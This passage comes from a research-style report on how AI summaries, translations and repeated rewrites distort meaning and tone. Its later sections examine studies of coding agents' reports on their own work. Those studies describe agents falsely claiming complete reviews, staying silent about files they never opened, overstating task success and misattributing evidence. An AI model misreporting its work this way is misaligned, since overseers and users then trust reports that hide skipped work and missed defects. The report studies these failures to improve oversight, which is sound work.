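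Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries to find out why. They suggest that praise often depends on positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which summaries easily lose, while criticism is more often the substance of the article, so summaries tend to keep it. They also noticed that criticism of Republicans tended to be an article's only subject, while criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in articles that favoured Republicans. The labels fit this, since 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican but only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

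The explanation rests on only twenty articles, and Xia and colleagues offer it as a partial one. It cannot explain differences between browsers, because all three summarised the same articles. Edge made 53% of the pro-Republican articles more neutral and Comet only 31%, but their rates for anti-Republican articles were similar (24% and 20%). Edge also described its summary as "neutral" in the opening line for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content.

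If the findings about praise and criticism are right, summaries of agents' logs could show the same difference. They would then omit an agent's favourable remarks about its own work more easily than a user's detailed complaint. None of these studies tested this.

### Summaries that sound worse than the article

Some summaries were less neutral than the original articles. Xia and colleagues examined 159 neutral articles whose summaries were more negative in all three browsers, and 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose summaries did in all three. They found few signs of invented facts. The summaries had mostly condensed the criticism and dropped the context that softened it.

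For example, an MSNBC article devoted 20 paragraphs to a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks", with quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened by stating that the payments would almost certainly not happen. Weaker hedging contributed to the change, much as it makes scientific claims sound more certain. Another article began by reporting that firefighters had a fire under control, then described how it started. The summaries put the events in chronological order, which was enough to raise the fear score.

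Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, call this kind of influence framing, in which selective emphasis and omission shape how a reader interprets an event. A sentence-by-sentence check is poorly suited to finding it, since every sentence in the reordered account of the fire could be correct.

The article's subject may also affect the direction of the change. For articles about immigration, crime and the conflict between Israel and its neighbours, browsers introduced fear at a slightly higher rate than they reduced it, though the differences were not statistically significant. Even so, an overseer should not correct every summary by the same amount on the assumption that it understates the alarm in its source.

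### Does training on human preferences cause the change?

One proposed cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people which of two outputs is better, train a reward model to predict their answers, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's word choices diverge from those of the version it started as.

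Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, tested this with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The models summarised Reddit posts and news articles with clearly positive or negative sentiment. The baseline version had been trained only on example summaries, while other versions had also been trained on human preferences afterwards.

The main measure was the variance of sentiment scores across all the summaries. Lower variance means the summaries are more alike in sentiment. RLHF reduced it from the baseline's 0.210 to 0.184, 0.121 or 0.073, depending on the strength of the KL penalty. These are drops of 12%, 42% and 65%, although the paper's headline figure is 30–40%. A simpler method that learns from the preferences without a separate reward model also reduced variance, to between 0.141 and 0.168.

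Low variance alone does not prove neutrality, because equally gloomy summaries would also have low variance. But three annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries and also rated the RLHF versions as more neutral. Since both versions started from the same model, the experiment is reasonable evidence that preference training made the tone of these two models more neutral.

The paper's more specific claim, that the KL penalty is the main cause, has much weaker support. The penalty pulls the model back towards the baseline, which had the highest variance, 0.210. A stronger pull should therefore bring the variance closer to that figure, yet the reported variance fell to 0.073. Krasitskii and colleagues say the penalty suppresses rare words, including emotional ones, but this does not explain why the summaries would contain less emotion than the baseline's.

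They also traced the training signal on emotional words to its components, and report that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative signal. Their table does not appear to support this. Each component's positive and negative shares add up to 1, so the 82% seems to be the share of the penalty's own signal that was negative, compared with 58% for the reward model and 75% for a third component that limits the size of each update. These shares cannot show which component had the largest effect.

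A further experiment supports the paper's case better. It intervened directly by relaxing the penalty for emotional words, which raised the variance from 0.121 to as much as 0.167. But other results in the paper are inconsistent. According to the text, summaries written in the model's own words lost the most variance, yet the accompanying table gives them a higher variance than summaries made of extracted sentences.

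Xia and colleagues say that their audit cannot identify why the browsers' summaries are more neutral. They list the model's design, hidden instructions, safety policies and the interface as possible causes. Edge calls some of its summaries "neutral", which would fit with an instruction to write neutrally. If instructions are the cause, a developer of oversight tools could change them, whereas an effect of training would be harder to remove.

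### Product reviews and interviews

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, found that summaries changed the sentiment of their source in 26.42% of cases, averaged across models. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the models were GPT-3.5-turbo and five open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters and three with only about three or four billion. These models are small and old, so the rate is weak evidence about the models that write summaries in late 2026.

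An earlier version of the work, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gives the direction of the changes for four of the models. GPT-4o-mini labelled 1,000 broadcast interviews from NPR and CNN, 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews, and the summaries of each as positive, neutral or negative. Adding up the reported shifts gives the percentage of summaries that moved towards or away from neutral.

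| Model | Interviews, towards | Interviews, away | Reviews, towards | Reviews, away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.1 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.2 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 15.5 | 9.9 | 28.1 | 2.4 |

Reviews clearly moved towards neutral, mostly because summaries toned down praise. The tendency was much weaker for interviews, where many negative ones became neutral but nearly as many neutral ones became negative.

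A summary can get a different label from the original without being misleading. One customer praised a tablet's apps and wallpaper, then listed its faults and said they were returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary cut most of the praise but kept the faults and the decision to return the tablet, which is arguably what another shopper most needs to know.

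UC San Diego also describes a test of whether such changes affect decisions. Seventy people read either original reviews or summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The reported "32% more likely" is a difference of 32 percentage points. The researchers chose extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version's data, at most 4% of any model's summaries completely reversed positive and negative, so the experiment shows how much a rare error can affect decisions, not the effect of a typical summary.

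Telling the model to preserve the tone made little difference. When Alessa and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment, its rate of tone changes went from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews and from 14.5% to 15.2% for reviews. None of the 18 remedies they tried worked for every model and type of text.

### Arguments with fewer stated reasons

Models change the content of a text even when asked only to improve it, which is a common request for reports. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had models improve student essays and very short argumentative texts, then compared the results with the originals on 57 measures. Most of their detailed results come from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

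The improved essays were 5% to 37% shorter on average, while the very short texts grew by about 40%. The essays lost between 2.5 and 8.9 premises (reasons given for a claim) per text, but the number of claims changed by less than half a claim per text.

The loss of premises may be smaller than it looks. The software that counted them assigned one label to each sentence, with 77% accuracy. If a model joined a claim and its premise into one sentence, the premise would disappear from the count even though it was still in the text. Huber and Niklaus suspect that this happened often, and their other results support this. On average, Llama 3.1 merged sentences between three and eight times per essay but deleted fewer than one. They also read ten texts from each collection and saw no large changes in content, though they did not check whether each reason survived.

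Huber and Niklaus conclude that the tone also became more neutral. This is their least reliable finding, because the paper's counts of sentiment shifts do not match the accompanying percentages.

Two reviewers who did not know which text was which preferred the improved version 79% of the time, although they agreed with each other on only about 66% of the texts. A rewrite could read better without being better supported. For example, one student had argued, with little explanation, that GPS errors could send self-driving cars down flights of stairs, and the model kept the claim without explaining it. When an original cited references, the model sometimes invented more. An overseer could easily mistake a polished report's fluency for care with the facts.

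Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, report a more direct effect on what people argue. In their user study, extensive use of a model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer. This is a relative increase, so it does not mean that 70% of the essays were neutral. If participants chose how much to use the model, some of the difference may also be because people without a firm opinion relied on it more.

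A second part of the work avoids that problem by using essays that people wrote in 2021, before such models were widely available. Abdulhai and colleagues asked models to revise these essays using expert feedback. Even when asked only for grammar edits, the models significantly changed the meaning. This matters for organisations that keep records, because they may not think to check an incident report after a grammar edit. The safest practice would be to keep the unedited version and compare the two.

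### Neutral wording and evidence of severity

Neutral wording can help someone who has to judge a case. Writers choose angry or alarming words partly for effect, and a summary without them lets the reader concentrate on what happened. In the browser audit, summaries were more objective than the original for 72.7% of articles with a personal tone, and they reduced clickbait or sensationalism in 86.6% of the articles that contained it. A neutral summary of an agent's log may also remove some of the agent's self-praise.

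Strong wording can make a report less credible too. *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 180 people in the US read news that a model had rewritten in neutral or extreme language. Extreme language made readers perceive more bias, though most other effects were small, according to slides from Sensify Lab (2026) at the University of Delaware. An overseer who thinks a warning is biased may dismiss it even when it is correct.

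The argument against neutral wording is that it can remove evidence of how serious an event is. Xia and colleagues note that journalists' tone often conveys how important or urgent an event is. A user's furious message to an agent may be the first sign that the agent has destroyed her files, and summarizing it as "the user raised a concern about file handling" would hide that. Summaries of customer calls have the same problem, because the caller's anger may be the reason to review the call.

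Flattening also makes it harder to decide which case to open first. Overseers often work through many reports, and Anthropic's monitoring system uses a grade of potential harm to choose which ones reach a person. The browser audit suggests that the softening is uneven, since it varied with the emotion, the browser and the political stance of the article. If two incidents were equally serious, one could therefore sound more serious than the other in the summaries, whereas uniform softening would still let the worst cases stand out.

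Much of this conflict goes away if the summary states the severity as a fact. "The server refused an agent's attempt to delete a backup" contains no emotional language, but any reader can see that the attempt was serious. A tone classifier would probably score a euphemism such as "a permissions issue" the same, so measuring tone cannot show how often a neutral summary hides something serious.

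## Repeated translation and paraphrase

Suppose an agent has been helping a customer in Thai, and its overseer reads only English. One model translates the transcript, another summarises each part of the translation, and a third combines the summaries into a report, so the overseer reads text that has been rewritten three times. Anthropic's monitoring of computer use already summarises summaries, and translation would add another step.

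*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that ordinary summarising and memory compression often removed the word "unverified" from claims that an agent had permission to act, so the model monitoring the agent read those claims as settled.

Researchers have studied longer chains of rewrites using versions of the game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. These studies mostly used news, fiction and office documents, so applying their results to agents' logs is an inference.

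### Into another language and back

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times, each time starting from the latest English version. They used 450 passages of 100 to 200 words from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. In the simplest set-up, one small open model (either Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B) did all the translation.

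Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored factual loss by checking each English version claim by claim against the original passage. The score is precision, the share of a version's claims that the original supports, so it does not measure omissions.

In one chain, Llama repeatedly translated a news report into Thai and back. The report was about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds the story was nearly intact, although the car was now only damaged. By round 10 a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock fell from it. By round 50 the bus had changed from the party at fault to the victim. It had received $50,000 in compensation because a rock hit it, and the story now included an explosion.

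The table gives the average fall in the factual score for the news articles. Larger numbers mean faster loss.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| German | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Dutch | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Vietnamese | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Chinese | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Thai | 0.018 | 0.038 |

These figures rank the languages but cannot be losses per round, because a score that starts at 1 can fall by at most 0.01 per round, on average, over 100 rounds. Thai was the worst language for both models on all three kinds of text. French was the best in five of the six combinations of model and text, though its lead over German and Dutch was usually small.

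Mohamed and colleagues attribute the ranking to each language's similarity to English and its share of the models' training data. The alphabet alone cannot explain the ranking, because Vietnamese uses Latin letters and still did worse than the three European languages. The experiment does not separate the effect of similarity from that of training data. If training data matters more, a model trained on more Thai text could do much better on Thai.

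Mixing models worked little better than using the weaker model alone. When the researchers chose Llama or Mistral at random for each translation through Thai, the fall was 0.035, compared with 0.038 for Mistral alone and 0.018 for Llama alone. A pipeline with one weak translator may therefore lose most of the benefit of a stronger one.

In the most complex set-ups, the text passed through several languages in each round. With French and Thai, and both models taking turns, the original supported 6.3% of the claims after ten rounds. Adding Chinese and German reduced this to 5.4%. But ten rounds take 30 translations with two languages and 50 with four, so the extra loss may come from the number of translations rather than the variety of languages. Adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, to the French and Thai chain raised the figure slightly, from 6.3% to 7.5%.

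### Lower temperature and stricter instructions

Mohamed and colleagues tested two remedies with Llama on 30 news articles, and report the results only as curves, without exact figures. In the first test, they translated the articles through French at temperatures from almost 0 to 1. Near 0, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. At 1, it fell fastest and was still falling at the end.

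After 100 rounds near temperature 0, one article still reported that UEFA had fined the English and Irish football associations because of booing during their national anthems. At 0.75, it reported that the anthems themselves "were deemed offensive". At 1, it mentioned only "incidents" before the match.

The second test compared a bare request to translate, the standard request to preserve all the meaning, and a strict version that also told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. Translations kept more facts when the wording was stricter. This seems to conflict with Peters and Chin-Yee's finding that asking for accuracy made summaries overgeneralise more, but a translator can follow an instruction to omit nothing, while a summariser has to leave details out.

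A rumour experiment in *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) is consistent with the translation test. The message's similarity to the original fell significantly faster when there was no instruction to pass it on "as accurately as possible". The experiment measured only similarity, so it does not show how the message's content changed.

### Where texts settle

An earlier experiment did measure the direction of drift. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 steps. Each chain used the same model throughout, either GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B or one of two sizes of Llama 3. The model got the same instruction at every step, which was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it.

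Software scored every version on four properties:

- Toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, quickly fell to almost zero.
- Positivity kept roughly its original spread when models rephrased, but the two looser instructions pulled texts towards a more positive tone.
- Reading difficulty could survive one step and still change greatly over many.
- Length moved in different directions. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them.

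Perez and colleagues call the value towards which a property settles an attractor. To estimate it, they fitted a straight line relating each property's final value to its original value:

final = *a* + *b* × original

If the same line also describes each later set of 50 steps, the property stops changing at *a*/(1 − *b*), and the strength of the pull toward that value is 1 − *b*. In an invented example where *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2, the property settles at 0.5 and the strength is 0.8. Two texts that start far apart on this property, at 0.9 and 0.1, move to 0.58 and 0.42 after 50 steps and are almost alike after 100, at 0.516 and 0.484.

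The pull was stronger when instructions were looser. On the scale from 0 to 1, it was between 0.22 and 0.42 stronger when models continued a text than when they rephrased it. The smaller Llama also received requests for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical", and the pull grew with the freedom allowed for every property except length. A request to "write up the incident" leaves more freedom than a request to rephrase the log, so it may result in a stronger pull towards the model's usual style.

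One of the starting texts was a furious message in which a Vietnam veteran quoted another person's taunts about his service and called that person an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard". After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the message was about ending a friendship over "disrespectful comments" and a lack of empathy. The final version kept the complaint but dropped the quoted taunts, which a moderator would need to judge harassment. It also introduced a friendship, although the original began by denying that there was one.

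Real pipelines usually give each model a different job. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes a system that interviews a sender, extracts the information and then answers a recipient's questions. Each handover lost or distorted information, and the wording became more abstract. The answers presented facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence. This fits Belem and colleagues' finding that certainty can keep rising over five paraphrases.

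A text can also stop changing after it has lost some of its original meaning. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times in a row. When the model always chose the most likely next word, the output soon repeated one sentence or alternated between a few. Llama-3.1-8B dropped the "we" from "We begin with a prologue" and produced a sentence about "the story", which then alternated with one about "the narrative". An overseer who compared only the latest two versions would see a stable text and miss the earlier change. Geng and colleagues measured similarity and variety, but not the direction of the changes.

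### Do stronger models avoid the problem?

Repeated rewriting largely preserves facts when the task is simple copying. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models a work brief containing twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a task, when it was due and what was forbidden. Each model saw only the previous message and had to reissue the whole brief. After six handovers, a strong model had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format. Telling it to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly raised this to 100%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%.

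Accurate copying also preserves errors. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name reached the end of 83% to 100% of them, depending on the format. Zeng also argues that heavy loss requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. Summarising is such a task, so we can infer little about summaries of summaries from the strong model's result.

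*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested harder edits on real documents from 52 professional fields. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each chain had ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and software written for each field compared the result with the original.

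On a scale where 100% means an intact document, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9% after 20 edits, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%. The average for all 19 models was about 50%. Progress had been fast, as the tested version of GPT-4o, released 16 months before GPT-5.4, scored 14.7%. Developers have since released stronger models, so scores in late 2026 are probably higher.

The pattern of errors may matter more to an overseer than the averages. Most of the damage came from occasional round trips that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while others were nearly perfect. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of chains had at least one such drop after one round trip, and 38.1% after ten. A few spot checks could therefore find only good copies. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. Laban and colleagues point out that readers may notice deletions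 because the document shrinks, but have to read carefully to find alterations.

In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 did more damage when its edits varied. It scored 66.9% after 20 varied edits, compared with 87.1% after 20 edits that repeated one kind of edit and its reversal. Splitting, merging and classifying were among the hardest operations. An oversight pipeline that divides a transcript and combines summaries of the parts also involves splitting and merging, although it doesn't have to reconstruct the original.

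Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce the damage by checking their work. It also notes that Python files lost less than 1% on average. Tools alone did not help in the original experiment, where all four models given tools to edit files and run code scored lower. None of these results shows whether the altered documents made events look better or worse.

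### High similarity with the opposite meaning

Several common similarity scores count the words that two texts share. The scores below compare the invented sentence "The server refused to let the agent delete the backup" with two rewrites of it. Each score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences.

| Rewrite | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The server agreed to let the agent delete the backup | 90% | Reversed |
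| The server blocked the agent from erasing the backup | 63% | Kept |

The false version scores higher because it changes only one word in ten. Deleting "may" from a sentence affects the score just as little, although it turns a possibility into a statement of fact. In a long report, either change would be hard to detect from the score because hundreds of other words would be unchanged.

Other scores compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Related words such as "blocked" and "refused" have similar embeddings, but so can two accounts of the same event that disagree about who did what. Laban and colleagues found that embeddings and model judges tended to overrate damaged documents that looked like the original. The ratings from GPT-5.4, the best general-purpose judge they tried, had a rank correlation of only 0.47 with the specialised scores when the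 two documents were of similar length.

A detail can be copied exactly and still end up in the wrong role. In the lorry story, the figure of 50,000 changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation. Zeng saw signs of the same problem in the small model's chains. In three of the five formats, the rate at which the original wording survived was higher than the rate at which a reader could answer questions correctly from the message. A check for drift therefore has to cover who did what to whom and how certain it was, as well as whether the names and numbers are still there.

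### Translating evidence before review

Reviewers may read moderated posts, witness statements or an agent's transcript in translation. They may have to decide who threatened whom, or whether a witness saw something or only heard about it. A fluent translation can keep every name and still change how such details relate to each other.

The translation chains are only a rough guide to how often this happens. They began in English, whereas foreign-language evidence is translated into English. Each round also contained two translations, and the scores do not show which one introduced an error. A reviewer usually reads text that has been translated once, so the losses after 10 or 100 rounds greatly overstate the risk. The ranking of languages is more useful, because it suggests that the same system could serve French speakers better than Thai speakers. An organisation that measured accuracy only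 on French cases would miss this difference.

The chains also had no human reviewers, so we cannot tell from them how often a mistranslation would change a decision. A reviewer who does not read Thai is unlikely to notice a mistranslation that reads fluently. Keeping the original beside the translation would let a Thai speaker check the few sentences on which the decision depends. The organisation could also remove a rewrite by having one model write the English summary directly from the Thai transcript, but then an English-speaking reviewer would have no full translation to check the summary against.

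## Coding agents' reports on their own work

A coding agent's self-report describes the agent's own work, unlike most of the earlier examples, in which a model rewrote something it had played no part in. Three studies from 2026 compared such reports with the agents' logs, but their percentages cannot be averaged or ranked against one another because each study counted something different. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents tasks and counted runs, where a run is one attempt at a task. Yang and colleagues counted reports and claims from developers' real sessions, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich counted the actions logged in such sessions.

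### Reviews that skip files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test made up of five file-review tasks. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. In the other two, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs or plans a software team's work from 519 documents. In the prompts, the researchers asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review, so every report had an obvious place to disclose a gap. They did not tell agents to hide anything.

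Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. To measure coverage, software searched the results of the agent's tool calls for lines that occur in only one file. If one such line appeared, the whole file counted as opened, which makes the test lenient. A file name alone did not count.

For each run that left at least one file unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's final message, its saved report and the list of unopened files. It then decided whether the agent had claimed to read everything, had not mentioned the unopened files or had admitted leaving them unopened. It judged each of these runs eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91% of them, so the labels are consistent but may still be wrong.

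Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). Of the reports on those 774 runs, 409 (52.8%) falsely claimed a complete review and 213 (27.5%) did not mention the unopened files. Together, these 622 misleading reports made up 80.4% of reports on incomplete runs and 54.6% of reports on all runs.

The table shows how the models reported their incomplete reviews. Each model had 100 runs, except Gemini with 40.

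| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
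| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |

The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, so its reports would score well on a claim-by-claim check, but it didn't mention the gap in coverage in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 always described its coverage, but more than half of these descriptions were false.

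Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. In another run, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the payments service's 221 files, but wrote that it had read all 221 and added "not a sample". It missed a defect in one of the 46 files it had skipped.

Other reports misled without a false statement. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but it had not opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. Claude Opus 5, by contrast, reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap".

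The overall rate of incomplete reviews should not be applied to ordinary coding work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. However, the lenient definition of an opened file makes the agents look more thorough than they were. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

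### What the false claims conceal

Each task also contained one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm whose automatic response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects (720 of 1,237), compared with 32.4% (342 of 1,055) for agents that opened every file. The first rate is about 1.8 times the second, which is the paper's headline figure.

A false claim that the review was complete does harm because a reader who believes it has no reason to look again. The claim does not itself cause the missed defects, which depend largely on what the agent read. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and fewer than 2% when they had not.

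Agents that admitted a gap missed an even larger share of defects, 76.8% (367 of 478). Admissions were more common in the proof task, where defects were harder to find, so the higher rate does not mean honest agents are worse reviewers. The figure of 1.8 pools all five tasks, so differences between them could affect it too. But readers of the honest reports at least knew that defects might remain.

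### When subagents do the reading

A coding agent can hand parts of a task to subagents, which work separately and return their own reports. The main agent's final report is therefore partly a rewrite of other rewrites. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with three Claude and three GPT models. The agent had to use subagents for substantial parts of the review in half the runs and was forbidden to do so in the other half.

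| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, so an overseer would receive fewer misleading reports overall. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent admitted it only 6.2% of the time (12 of 195), compared with 19.3% (66 of 342) without subagents. Explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3% of incomplete reviews, while failures to mention the gap rose from 20.2% to 43.6%.

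This does not prove that delegation makes agents less honest. The reviews left incomplete may differ from those the subagents finished. The main agent may also not have known about the gap. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as a claim contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context, but they pooled the tool results of the main agent and its subagents. If a subagent skipped a file but reported that it had covered its share, the main agent's fault might be passing on that claim without checking it.

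Claude Fable 5 handled this better in one report. It listed which parts it had read itself and which it had delegated to a subagent, and said it had independently verified the subagent's main findings. An overseer could therefore tell which claims rested on a second-hand account.

### Unfaithful claims in real sessions

Yang and colleagues' sample is closer to everyday work, because developers had chosen the tasks. Of the 435 reports, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim. The true share may be higher, since Yang and colleagues could not tell from the records whether some claims were faithful but kept the reports containing those claims in the total.

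They used a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of mistakes agents make. A user had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. The shares below add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch |
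| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when its directory listing showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed an audio component for silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" when the health check applied to an older version |

Most of these agents had done real work. In one session, a user reported that a program was failing because its database tables did not exist. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables and said this ensured the tables would exist when needed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that the routine discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment. The agent had truthfully reported the edit but had no evidence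 that it worked.

Passing tests can make such a claim more convincing. One agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the test and its conditions, and said that it had not yet checked startup in the real program.

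The audio example also involved certainty distortion. A delegated assessment had suggested that the component might not be receiving sound. In the final report, the main agent stated as fact that the component carried no audio data. Belem and colleagues found the same kind of shift when models paraphrased single sentences, but in this case it could have led an engineer to spend hours repairing the wrong part.

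The 69.3% covers only mistakes that users noticed and agents admitted. Users can easily notice a false claim that a program works when the program fails, but they may never challenge a wrong explanation for a fault that has gone away. Overstated success could therefore be a smaller share of all unfaithful claims.

Users needed another 4.3 messages on average (median three) to correct the problem. The agents' recorded work on it averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6) and exceeded 32 minutes in a tenth of cases. These times exclude the gaps before each user reply, so they do not measure how long people spent reading and testing. They include software repairs, some of which would have been necessary even after an honest report.

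A model labelled 40% of the users' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. The rate was still 31% after excluding each user's first complaint. Broken software may have annoyed the users as much as the inaccurate report did.

### Most omitted actions are routine

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed the same public collection of sessions, SWE-chat, from which Yang and colleagues drew their reports. Developers volunteer their logs to it, and about 83% of its sessions use one tool, Claude Code. The two studies could therefore share any bias in the collection. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls, and calculated omission for each session with both a report and a log:

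omission = 1 − (logged actions that the report mentions ÷ all logged actions)

The average was 0.906 over 5,115 sessions. This is the figure behind the earlier statement that agents mention about one action in eleven.

They also gave each report to a model and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing or running a command. They scored the list with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. For example, if a log contains three reads and two edits, and the model lists one edit and one command, then one of its two items is right (precision 0.5) and it has recovered one of the five actions (recall 0.2), so F1 is 0.29. The average F1 in the study was 0.20 and the median was 0.14. A reader with only the report can therefore recover little of the process, even at the level of action types.

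Omission scores are high partly because of how omission was measured. Each claim in a report could match only one action, so an agent that wrote "I updated all twelve files" would get credit for one edit. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report had four claims, which would give an omission score of 0.93 even if every claim were true and well chosen.

Most omitted actions are routine steps that overseers don't need to hear about. An omission does harm when it hides something that would change the overseer's decision, such as a deletion, a skipped test or a change outside the task. The omission rate gives these no extra weight. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 1,148 of the logged actions, or 0.3%, matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as recursive deletions. Reporting none of these commands instead of all of them would raise the overall omission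 rate by only 0.3 percentage points. An overseer would learn more from a separate omission rate for such commands.

The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The difference is statistically significant but too small to identify bad sessions.

### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

Agents often state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether a report resembles that plan more than it resembles what the agent did. They converted the plan, the log and the report into sequences of action types, then calculated a score that they call repair:

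drift towards the plan = (report steps found in the plan − report steps found in the log) ÷ report steps

The steps "found" are the longest series that appears in both sequences in the same order, even if other steps come in between. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

A second measure gives the agent's departure from its plan:

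divergence = 1 − (plan steps found in the log ÷ plan steps)

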